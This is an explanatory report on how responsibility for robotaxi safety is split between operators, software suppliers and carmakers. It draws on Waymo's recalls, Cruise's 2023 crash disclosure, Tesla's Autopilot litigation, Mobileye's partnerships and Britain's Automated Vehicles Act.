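Remote assistants can make mistakes. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account of one. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up pupils with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The software sent an assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

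The software had stopped the car correctly, and a remote assistant's answer set it moving again. Because Waymo runs both the software and the remote assistance, it can compare the camera footage with the assistant's answer, then change the training, the question or the software. If one company had supplied the software and another had hired the assistants, each would have had only part of the evidence.

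Waymo also decides where and when its cars drive. In spring 2026 it found that on faster roads its cars might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator. Waymo had no permanent fix yet, so it updated the cars' maps and tightened its limits on driving in bad weather. Every affected car had these changes by 20 April, NHTSA noted. In May Waymo suspended service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and flooding, SFist (2026) reported. A company that had sold the cars could also have sent out new maps, but it would have had trouble stopping the owners from driving in bad weather.

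Waymo operates its own robotaxis but contracts out some of the maintenance. In Austin and Atlanta, passengers book its cars through Uber, which arranges cleaning and repairs, while Waymo runs the driving system and handles roadside breakdowns. A dirty sensor might therefore be a contractor's fault, but Waymo can still keep a car in the depot if its sensors aren't working.

When something goes wrong on the road, Waymo has to deal with the police, the fire service and regulators. On 23 January 2026, one of its cars struck a child near an elementary school. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the formal crash report five days later. Rules that California adopted in April 2026 require robotaxi companies to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. According to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, police can also cite a company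 for its cars' traffic violations, and officials can send an electronic request for it to direct its cars out of an area within two minutes. A company needs live control of its fleet to meet that deadline.

### Waymo's crash comparisons

An operator knows how many miles its cars have driven and how many crashes they have had, so it can calculate a crash rate. A company that sells its driving system as a component may have to ask its customers for both numbers.

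Kristofer Kusano and other Waymo researchers compared the company's cars with human drivers in a 2025 paper in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. The paper covered 56.7 million miles driven with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. The researchers took the human baseline from police-reported crashes in the same areas, weighted it towards the places where Waymo drives most, and adjusted it for unreported injuries.

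Waymo now claims a larger reduction, 95% for serious crashes, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. These are Waymo's own analyses, but outsiders can check the crash counts against the reports Waymo must file with NHTSA. The error in the baseline would have to be implausibly large for a reduction of this size to actually be an increase.

The main limitation of the 2025 study is its coverage. It left out freeways, where a mistake at high speed can do much more damage. It also included too few miles to compare deaths, because American drivers cover nearly 100 million miles for each person killed. And any study of crashes leaves out dangerous driving that doesn't cause one. Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses and drove into closed freeway lanes without hitting anyone, so none of those events would have worsened its crash rate.

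### Eleven cars in closed freeway lanes, after the fix

Waymo's attempts to keep its cars out of freeway construction zones show what an operator can do about a fault and how long the fault can persist after the first repair. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) includes Waymo's dated chronology of the early part of this effort.

On 11 April 2026 a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past a sign closing a ramp and into a planned construction zone, and on 19 April five more did so. Waymo's Field Safety Committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving until the company had made its cars better at recognising and responding to closures. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes where construction was under way. The committee restricted freeway driving again the following day, until Waymo's engineers had found the causes.

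They found that the software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave more weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Waymo's Safety Board, a more senior body, asked for more information on 1 June and a week later decided on a recall, which in this industry often means a software update. The new software slowed the cars when it detected a possible construction zone and ranked such zones above other hazards. Waymo also gave its remote assistants more ability to help a car that had entered one. It began installing the software on 16 June, began returning to freeways on 25 June, and had updated every driverless car by 29 June, six weeks after the Bay Area incidents.

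A carmaker that recalls cars it has sold must write to the owners, and some never respond. Waymo owned all 3,871 cars in this recall, so it didn't have to send letters or get anyone's permission.

The repair did not keep Waymo's cars out of closed freeway lanes, which they entered eight more times between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo updated the software again on 6 November, and that three days later three cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones. The next day, a Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past police who were deliberately slowing traffic.

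On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then withdrew from freeways everywhere else, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. It had been using freeways in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* notes that California's restriction will stay until Waymo corrects the problems.

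On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 cars. One concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, a fault Waymo had already fixed. The other concerned the closed lanes, and at the end of November Waymo's only remedy was to keep its cars off freeways. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn's closed-lane incidents.

In May, Waymo intervened within a day. In the autumn, it kept its cars on freeways through eight incidents while it worked on another update. It could have taken them off at any time, but it loses passengers each day they are off the freeways, and it may have been confident in the repair. California had less information than Waymo and no passengers to lose, and it acted two days after the last three cars entered closed lanes.

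The school-bus recall was similar. Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known incident in September 2025, although no police officer had issued a ticket for it. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the fault came from a software release that changed how the cars predicted other vehicles' movements. After stopping for a bus, a car could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on. Waymo's ability to update its whole fleet at once let the fault spread, but also let the company send a correction to all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November 2025.

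Austin's school district, whose buses carry cameras that record passing traffic, reported five incidents after Waymo had assured it that the problem was solved, according to The Robot Report. The district asked Waymo to stop driving while buses were loading and unloading, but Waymo declined because it considered its fixes sufficient, as Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the repair was adequate. The agency said most of the incidents identified in its earlier investigation happened after Waymo finished the update, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The inquiry is not a finding against Waymo, which says it has had no citations since March.

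### What Cruise left out

Late on 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her and stopped. Its software then tried to pull over while she was underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise could have given a full account of the crash, because it owned the car, held the video and sensor records, and had staff working on the crash that night. By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew that the car had dragged the pedestrian. But the company's public statements focused on the driver who had fled, and its first written report to NHTSA left out the dragging.

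Cruise and the California DMV gave different accounts of the video Cruise showed the DMV the next day. The DMV said it saw only the part up to the first stop, and learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise said it had played the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff had intended to let the video "speak for itself" in meetings with regulators and did not mention the dragging aloud. A poor internet connection sometimes interrupted the video. The firm found no proof that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators.

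The DMV suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October 2023. It cited "an unreasonable risk to public safety" and stated that Cruise had not initially disclosed all the video, as InsideEVs reported. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide and recalled 950 cars to change the software that had made the car pull over. Its chief executive resigned, and it dismissed nine other executives and about a quarter of its staff.

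The fines came later and were small, about $2.1 million in total. Cruise paid $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates taxi services, and $1.5 million to NHTSA for failing to report the crash fully. In November 2024 it admitted to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. A month later GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, blaming the cost of expansion and growing competition. It had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise by then.

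The suspension hurt Cruise far more than the fines, because the company could not carry passengers in California without a permit. A state that issues permits can shut down an operator within weeks, while the criminal case against Cruise took more than a year. Britain is taking a related approach by licensing robotaxi operators. No comparable permit exists for a company that sells a chatbot model to toymakers, so only OpenAI could cut off FoloToy's access to its model.

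Cruise also had a reason to say little. It was competing with Waymo in San Francisco, and less than two months before the crash it had won permission to charge for driverless rides throughout the city at all hours. A frank account of the crash would have put that permission at risk. Hopkins and colleagues predicted that a single firm controlling a whole AI system would have little incentive to admit fault, and Cruise's behavior fits that prediction well. But Cruise is only one company, and Waymo's same-day report about the injured child shows that an operator can behave differently.

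### Tesla's sold software and its taxi service

Tesla's driver-assistance products, Autopilot and the newer Full Self-Driving (Supervised), steer, brake and accelerate, but the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. Engineers call this Level 2 automation. A driverless Waymo car is at Level 4, which means the system handles all the driving within a limited area and doesn't need a human to take over. Tesla has developed its own driving software since its first supplier, Mobileye, ended their partnership in 2016.

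Tesla's taxi service began in Austin in June 2025 with ordinary Model Y cars. At first, a Tesla employee sat in the front passenger seat, ready to stop the car. In January 2026, the company began offering some rides without that employee.

| Question | Driver assistance in a car Tesla has sold | Tesla's driverless taxi service |
|---|---|---|
| Who watches the road? | The owner or whoever is driving | Tesla's software, with a Tesla employee on board in some cars |
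| Who monitors the system? | The driver during the trip, and Tesla through the data the car sends | Tesla |
| Who reports crashes to NHTSA? | Tesla, for serious crashes it learns about | Tesla, including many minor crashes |
| Who pays after a crash? | Usually the driver and the driver's insurer, but also Tesla if a court finds it liable | Tesla or its insurer, if the taxi is at fault |

Tesla keeps more access to the cars it sells than a company keeps to a model after publishing its weights. The cars send Tesla data, and it can update their software remotely. Tesla also does some user enforcement. A cabin camera checks whether the driver is paying attention, and the software locks out drivers who repeatedly ignore its warnings. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States, to strengthen Autopilot's warnings, mostly by remote update.

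But the owner still has some control. Four months after that recall, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the new warnings were enough, because cars that already had them were still crashing. The agency noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse it. Waymo's passengers, by contrast, can't change a setting to let a car drive into construction zones again. Tesla could impose stricter software on everyone, but owners paid for these features and may resent losing them, much as a bank resents losing its exemption from data storage.

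### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, 22, who was standing beside the Chevrolet, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Benavides's family and Angulo settled with McGee and sued Tesla.

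They argued that Tesla had exaggerated what Autopilot could do, monitored drivers poorly, and let them use it on roads it was not designed for. Tesla blamed McGee. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control, and he admitted he should have been watching the road.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It valued the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to $243 million. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict and wrote that the evidence "more than supports" it, as Insurance Journal (2026) reported.

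The verdict treats safety as a task shared by the driver and the developer. McGee had agreed to watch the road, but Tesla had designed the system that was supposed to keep him watching. This places more responsibility on the seller than OpenAI accepts for its API customers' products, although OpenAI, unlike Tesla, does not design the product people use.

Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending. The Chamber and other business groups have asked the court to throw out the verdict, arguing that it expands the law by requiring carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. This objection has some force against the claim that Autopilot should have braked in time, because few if any cars in 2019 could have done so while the driver was pressing the accelerator. It is weaker against the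 claim that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads. GM's rival system, Super Cruise, already worked only on mapped highways, and the National Transportation Safety Board had recommended such limits to Tesla in 2017.

Other critics object mainly to the size of the punishment. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) points out that the jury found the driver primarily responsible and argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to reverse the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Applying that limit to Tesla's share of the compensation would reduce the punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million.

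Within minutes of the crash, the car sent Tesla a package of video and sensor data. When the plaintiffs in the lawsuit asked for it, Tesla said it could not find any such data. A specialist working for the plaintiffs recovered the package from the car's computer, and Tesla then acknowledged having had a copy on its servers. Tesla denied deliberately concealing it. The plaintiffs obtained the data only because they had sued and hired someone who could extract it.

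### Crash reports and the Cybercab

Since 2021 an NHTSA order has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving and driver assistance. Tesla faces different rules for its driver assistance and its robotaxis. For driver assistance, a company has to report a crash if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact and somebody died or went to hospital, an airbag went off, or the car hit a pedestrian or cyclist. For driverless systems, the order also covers lesser injuries and crashes with property damage above $1,000. Companies have to report only the crashes they know about, and they usually have five days to report a serious one.

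Tesla has not always met the crash-reporting deadline for the cars it sells. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry because Tesla had submitted many reports several months after the crashes. Tesla attributed the delay to a data-collection problem, which it said it had fixed.

Tesla reported 14 crashes involving its Austin robotaxis between June 2025 and mid-January 2026. This is a high number for a small fleet that mostly had an employee on board, but the taxis had covered too few miles for a precise crash rate. Tesla marked its descriptions of the crashes as confidential, so outsiders could see that a taxi had hit a fixed object, for example, but not how it happened or whether the employee had tried to intervene. Waymo let NHTSA publish its descriptions of similar crashes. Tesla had at least as much information about its taxis as about its customers' cars, yet it told the public very little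 about either.

On 3 September 2026 Tesla began carrying passengers in the Cybercab, a car with no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. NHTSA opened an investigation the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. American carmakers certify their own new models as meeting federal safety standards, as Tesla did for the Cybercab. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency wants to see the process and technical data behind the certification. It will consider how far Tesla relied on a judgment that some of the standards do not apply to such a car. DaSilva (2026) reports in *Tesla Officially Launches Cybercab And Is Immediately Hit With NHTSA Safety Probe* that Tesla insists the rules on manual controls don't apply.

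The investigation concerns paperwork and design, and NHTSA has not alleged that the Cybercab is dangerous. But if Tesla misjudged a standard, the error would matter more in a Cybercab than in a Model Y, because a passenger who sees a crash coming has no brake pedal to press. Tesla is now responsible for every safety task that a driver would have done, and nobody outside the company checked the certification before the car began carrying passengers.

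### Why the crash records are hard to compare

Comparing the crash rates of Tesla's taxis and its customers' cars does not isolate the effect of operating the service. Attentive owners and employees in the taxis both prevent some crashes that the software would have caused. Owners use driver assistance all over the country and often on highways, where crashes are rarer but more severe, whereas the taxis began on city streets in Austin. The reporting criteria also differ, so a scraped bumper that costs $1,500 to repair counts in one set of reports but not in the other.

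The level of automation changes along with the form of sale. Tesla's taxi passengers have no duty to watch the road because the cars are meant to drive themselves. If Tesla sold a fully driverless car to a family, the family would own the car but not be its driver, so Tesla would have to take on much of the monitoring it does for its taxis. Any remaining differences between that car and the taxis would be better evidence of the effect of selling.

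The cases show that operating a fleet gives a developer more power to intervene. Waymo took its cars off freeways within a day in May 2026 and sent all of them new software in June without having to ask an owner. Tesla can do the same with its taxis. Tesla can also monitor a great deal about the cars it has sold and update most of their software, but it cannot decide who drives them or when, and it has let owners undo part of a safety remedy.

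Operating a fleet did not make the companies more candid. Waymo and Cruise both had full records of their crashes. Waymo told NHTSA about the injured child within hours, but Cruise left out the worst part of what its car had done. By then Waymo had seen what happened to Cruise, and a federal order required it to report the crash anyway, so it may have reported promptly as much because of enforcement as on principle. The public learned what Cruise had left out because a state agency found out and withdrew Cruise's permits, and the data from McGee's car came out because the victims sued Tesla.

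## Mobileye, Volkswagen and British law: separating the driving-system supplier from the operator

Waymo and Tesla each develop driving software and run the taxis that use it, but most companies that make driving technology sell it to carmakers. Another company may then run the finished vehicles as taxis. Carmakers have bought safety-critical parts from suppliers for decades, and the industry has a formal method for handing over the safety work along with the part.

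### How ISO 26262 divides the work

ISO 26262 is an international standard for preventing dangerous faults in cars' electronics and software. Carmakers commonly require their suppliers to follow it, although it is not a law. A supplier that wants to sell one part to many carmakers often has to design it before knowing which vehicle it will go into. The standard's term for such a part is a "safety element out of context". The supplier writes down what it assumes about the vehicle, then designs and tests the part on that basis. The carmaker must check each assumption against the real vehicle. If one is wrong, somebody has to change the vehicle or the part and work out what else the change affects.

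Suppose a supplier makes a perception unit, consisting of a camera and a computer, that detects pedestrians and triggers the brakes. The supplier assumes that the camera will be 1.5 metres above the road. On a flat road, the unit can estimate a pedestrian's distance by dividing the camera's height by the tangent of the angle between the horizon and the pedestrian's feet. If the carmaker mounts the camera at 1.2 metres, every estimate is 25% too long, and a pedestrian 32 metres away seems to be 40 metres away. The supplier also assumes that the brakes respond within 0.2 seconds, but this car's brakes take 0.5. At 50 km/h, the car travels an extra four metres before it begins to slow. The car may therefore hit the pedestrian even though the camera and the brakes both work as their makers specified.

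The supplier also has to assume how dangerous a failure would be. ISO 26262 grades hazards from A to D according to how badly people could be hurt, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could prevent the harm. Grade D requires the most rigorous work. A supplier might choose a lower grade for its perception unit because a driver can brake. If a robotaxi company then removes the driver, the same failure may need a higher grade, even though the unit hasn't changed.

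When companies share development, they sign a development interface agreement, which assigns each safety task to one of them and lists the documents they must exchange. The supplier of a perception unit, for example, might test how well the unit recognises pedestrians, while the carmaker measures the camera's position and the brakes' response. OpenAI's guidance to its API customers covers some similar tasks, but it is mostly advice, and customers don't have to sign to accept responsibility for each task.

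The standard deals only with faults, which leaves an important gap for self-driving cars. A perception unit that runs perfectly but was never trained to expect people outside crossings has no fault in this sense. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers such shortcomings.

### The emergency brakes Uber switched off

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own driving system. Volvo's automatic emergency braking worked when a person was driving, but Uber had disabled it for whenever Uber's system was in control.

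Uber had technical reasons for switching off Volvo's system. Its radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's, so the two could interfere with each other. Volvo's brake module also had no rule for deciding which command to follow if both systems sent braking commands. But Uber did not fully replace what it had removed. To avoid braking for false alarms, it had programmed its own system to wait a second before responding to an emergency, and it relied on the safety driver to step in.

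The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her earlier path each time the classification changed. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to consider pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The safety driver was watching a television programme on a phone.

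In November 2019 the NTSB gave the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks inadequately, supervising its safety drivers poorly and doing too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention to automation that usually works. It traced these failings to a poor safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors. The NTSB did not list Volvo among the causes. It found that disabling Volvo's braking without fully replacing it had removed a layer of protection.

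Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash with its braking system on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 and slowed to below 10 miles per hour before impact in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result, but Uber's later changes suggest that Uber accepted that the braking system would have helped. Uber moved its radars to another frequency, agreed with Volvo which system's braking commands would take priority, and kept Volvo's emergency braking on during tests. The companies were able to make the two systems work together once someone was responsible for doing so.

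Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The only person a criminal court punished was the safety driver, who had no say in whether the car's emergency brakes were on. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

### Mobileye's dispute with Tesla

Mobileye, an Israeli company, has sold driving technology as a component for most of its history. Its chips and software, which interpret camera images, are in more than 230 million vehicles. Mobileye supplied them for the first version of Tesla's Autopilot. Tesla combined them with other sensors and its own software, chose how the car would respond, and decided what to tell drivers.

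In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove into the side of a lorry crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. Mobileye said its technology was meant to keep a car from hitting the back of the vehicle ahead and did not yet handle traffic crossing the car's path. In July it announced that it would stop supplying Tesla after the current generation.

The two companies then argued in public about why. Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, said that Tesla had taken safety too lightly with a system that could only assist a driver. Mobileye said it had warned Tesla in 2015 against letting people drive hands-free, and that Elon Musk had assured it drivers would have to keep their hands on the wheel. Tesla replied that it had always told drivers to stay alert, and that Mobileye was really objecting to Tesla's development of a rival vision system. Mobileye denied this. It may have been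 worried about both the misuse of its product and the loss of a customer.

In 2017 the NTSB supported part of Mobileye's complaint, finding that Autopilot's design had contributed to the Florida crash by letting the driver go for long periods without paying attention. But even if Mobileye was right, it had little power to intervene. It could object in private, as it says it did, and refuse to supply future cars. Tesla still controlled the cars already on the road, and Mobileye kept supporting the Autopilot system in them. OpenAI had more power over FoloToy's talking bear, because it could cut off the model from toys that children already owned.

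### Three parties behind a Volkswagen robotaxi

Mobileye now supplies a complete self-driving system, Mobileye Drive, for the robotaxis of MOIA, a Volkswagen subsidiary, rather than just the part that interprets images. Volkswagen builds the vehicle, an electric van called the ID. Buzz AD, and MOIA provides the software and services for running a fleet. MOIA runs its own service in Hamburg, but other companies can buy and operate the vans. Mobileye (2026) reported that Volkswagen was aiming for robotaxi services in six cities by the end of 2027 and more than 100,000 vehicles by the end of 2033.

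According to Mobileye (2026), MOIA was carrying members of the public in Hamburg by July 2026, with safety drivers on board. In Mobileye's *Second Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), Shashua said Mobileye expected to meet its performance targets for a launch in Orlando by the end of the year. Driverless commercial service in Los Angeles was scheduled for the second half of 2027. Gasgoo's *Mobileye Q3 FY2026 Revenue Edges Down 2% YoY to $492 Million* (2026) reported in November that testing in Orlando had begun on a closed track and that Norway had approved a public deployment.

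None of these companies can do all the safety work alone. If one of the vans brakes late, MOIA knows what happened on the trip, Mobileye can find out why the driving system responded as it did, and Volkswagen knows how the brakes should have behaved. MOIA can take the van out of service the same day, but for a lasting repair, Mobileye may have to rewrite software and Volkswagen may have to check that the new version still works with the vehicle.

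That extra check takes time, and Shashua expects faster testing and software updates when Mobileye works outside a carmaker. He is probably right, but a second company's check can also catch mistakes. Waymo's school-bus fault came from a software release that Waymo could send to its whole fleet without asking another company. A carmaker that insisted on its own tests might have delayed that release but also found the fault.

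### Mobileye's plan to operate its own taxis

On 16 June 2026 Mobileye (2026) announced that it would also own and run a robotaxi service, starting in a US city in 2027. It plans to begin with about 100 vehicles and add roughly 17,000 over the following five years. It will continue to sell Mobileye Drive to others. If the plan goes ahead, Mobileye will supply its driving system to one robotaxi service and operate another using the same system.

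| Task | Supplier to Tesla, until 2016 | Supplier to MOIA | Planned US service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving technology | Mobileye interpreted camera images, and Tesla did the rest | Mobileye | Mobileye |
| Finished vehicle | Tesla | Volkswagen | Mobileye, using another manufacturer's vehicle |
| Watching the road | The car's owner | Mobileye's system, with a safety driver during tests | Mobileye's system |
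| Responding to problems during a trip | The car's owner | MOIA or another fleet operator | Mobileye |
| Dealing with passengers | None to deal with | MOIA or another company | Mobileye, through its subsidiary Moovit |

As an operator, Mobileye would have to monitor its fleet, arrange remote help for cars that get stuck, and handle passengers' complaints. It would also decide where the cars drive and when to keep them in the depot. Shashua considers the most important new task to be taking responsibility for the vehicle when it leaves the workshop as a "fully validated driverless car". In ISO 26262's terms, Mobileye would have to check its own assumptions about the vehicle. It will still depend on subcontractors to provide the vehicles, install the driving system and handle local logistics, so it will need to divide some of the work by contract.

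Mobileye's reasons are mainly commercial. Shashua told analysts that a few years earlier the company had chosen the "safer route" of supplying technology to others. It now expects to earn five times as much per car by running the whole service. It estimates that each robotaxi will cost less than $100,000 to build and a few tens of thousands of dollars a year to run, and will bring in $125,000 a year. A car would then pay for itself in little more than a year, excluding the cost of developing the technology. Shashua also cited the growing supply of vehicles suitable for driverless use and the slow expansion of the leading robotaxi companies.

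Mobileye also expects to gain direct experience from operating the service and to show potential customers what its system can do. The experience should improve its safety work for customers too. For example, a remote assistant at Mobileye who keeps seeing cars stop for the same harmless object can report it to the engineers, who can fix the software for MOIA's vans as well as Mobileye's.

But the plan may make customers less willing to share information. Popa (2026), in *Mobileye to launch its own US robotaxi service in 2027*, points out that Mobileye will compete with some of the companies it supplies. An operator might hesitate to give a competitor detailed trip records, even if they would help the competitor fix a fault. Shashua says customers have responded well because the plan shows Mobileye's commitment to robotaxis, and Calcalist reports that Volkswagen has agreed to let Mobileye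 equip other carmakers' robotaxis. Neither statement shows how much data customers will share once Mobileye runs taxis in the same cities.

Mobileye has yet to show that its system can drive without a safety driver. In Globes' *Mobileye falls despite beating analysts on Q3* (2026), Shashua says that driverless performance remains "a critical milestone". He is stepping down as chief executive, and the company had not named a successor by late October. Its planned service is therefore evidence of which tasks a supplier expects to take on as an operator, but not of how well it will do them.

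### Wayve and the problem of unwritten assumptions

Wayve, a British company, licenses its driving system to carmakers, including Nissan. It also plans to supply Stellantis, the maker of Jeep, with a system for robotaxis on Uber's network. That project would involve three companies, as the MOIA project does, but no two belong to the same corporate group. Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026) explains that Wayve relies on end-to-end learning, in which a neural network learns to turn sensor data into driving decisions, and designs its system to work with many kinds of sensors and chips.

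This flexibility makes the system easier to sell but leaves more combinations to check. Useful assumptions may also be harder to write for a neural network than for a conventional part. A carmaker can measure a camera's height, but it cannot easily find out which features of a street the network has learned to rely on. Nissan plans to put Wayve's system in a van in Japan in the year ending March 2028. Nissan's technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, thinks no other system is more advanced, but he finds it hard to tell how Wayve's software reaches a decision.

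Wayve argues that hand-written safety rules fail in situations their authors did not foresee. Its own system maps the traffic around the car and identifies safe paths through it. Waymo also uses end-to-end learning but combines it with rules and detailed maps, which it considers necessary for safety at scale. Siddartha Khastgir, who studies autonomous driving at the University of Warwick, does not think either approach is inherently safer. Nissan must approve a vehicle whose most important component it cannot fully inspect, so it has to rely more on testing the finished van.

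### Britain's two responsible companies

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns safety duties to two roles. An authorised self-driving entity is accountable for whether the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. A licensed operator oversees journeys on which nobody aboard is responsible for the vehicle, such as robotaxi rides. The Act calls these "no-user-in-charge" journeys.

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, recommended the two roles in January 2022. They argued that a person who is not driving should not face prosecution for how the car drives. Someone else therefore had to be responsible, and the Commissions wanted regulators to know who before a crash, so that they would not have to trace the fault through a chain of suppliers. The Commissions left open whether the entity should be a carmaker or a software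 developer, because companies were dividing the work in different ways. But the entity had to know enough about the vehicle's safety to vouch for it, and have enough money to deal with problems such as a recall.

The Commissions proposed a separate operator because human drivers also notice flat tyres, move broken-down cars out of the way and speak to the police after a crash. If there is no driver, a company has to do those things, and the developer of the driving system may be badly placed to do them in every town where its customers run taxis.

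The self-driving entity has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the Act's self-driving test. To pass, the vehicle must drive acceptably safely and with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic laws. The principles behind the test must be designed to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. If a vehicle commits a traffic infraction or no longer passes the test, the government can suspend or withdraw its authorisation without the entity's consent. The government can also suspend the authorisation while it investigates a suspected failure.

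The operator has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. Like the self-driving entity, it must be competent, reputable and financially sound. The government can demand information from either company, and withholding it or giving a misleading answer is a crime. Cruise's incomplete account of its San Francisco crash shows why this power is useful. Detailed duties, such as how often to inspect a vehicle or how quickly to answer a call for help, will depend on regulations and licence conditions.

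One firm can be both the self-driving entity and the operator. A company organised like Waymo would probably hold both roles, and so might Mobileye if it brought its planned service to Britain. MOIA's arrangement would leave more to negotiate. Volkswagen could be the self-driving entity and MOIA the operator, leaving Mobileye with neither role although it wrote the driving software. Volkswagen would then answer to the government for software it could not rewrite, and would need a contract requiring Mobileye to provide repairs and evidence. The Act makes clear which company the regulator should contact, but doesn't guarantee that this company can fix the problem itself.

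Much of the scheme is not yet in place. The government cannot authorise any vehicle until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles, and operator licensing needs its own regulations. In June 2025 the government said it planned to have the full scheme in place in the second half of 2027, and to allow small commercial pilots from spring 2026 under a separate permit system in the same Act. Uber said in June 2026 that it expected London's first robotaxis within months. On the government's timetable, however, the division between entity and operator will not be tested in practice before late 2027.

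### A stranded taxi, a late update and a dirty sensor

Suppose a driverless taxi cannot interpret a temporary traffic light, so it stops at a junction and blocks an ambulance. The operator has to notice and either help the car move on or send somebody to collect it. If the operator employs too few people to do this promptly, it fails in its own duty. If the taxis keep stopping at temporary lights, the self-driving entity has to improve the software, and until it does, the government can restrict where the cars may drive themselves.

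Responsibility would be harder to divide for a mistake like the one in Austin, where a remote assistant wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus was not loading. In Britain the operator would normally be responsible for the assistant. But the developer of the driving system would have decided what the car asked, and could have made it wait when the answer contradicted its cameras. Regulators would have to examine both the assistant's answer and the developer's design.

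The two companies have different incentives when a software update is overdue. Suppose the self-driving entity releases a safety repair, but the operator waits a week to install it because each taxi loses an evening's fares in the depot. The entity must still ensure that the vehicle passes the self-driving test, so its responsibility doesn't end when it releases the update. It could program the cars not to carry passengers until the repair is installed. The operator's licence could also set a deadline for installing it. If a taxi injures somebody in the meantime, a 2018 law generally requires the insurer to compensate the victim without waiting for the companies to settle who was at fault. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible.

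If a sensor is covered in mud, the operator would naturally be responsible for cleaning it, and the self-driving entity for making sure the car detects the dirt. The operator is at fault if the car reports a blockage and the operator sends it out anyway. If the car drives at full speed with a blocked sensor and reports nothing, the entity's design is flawed.

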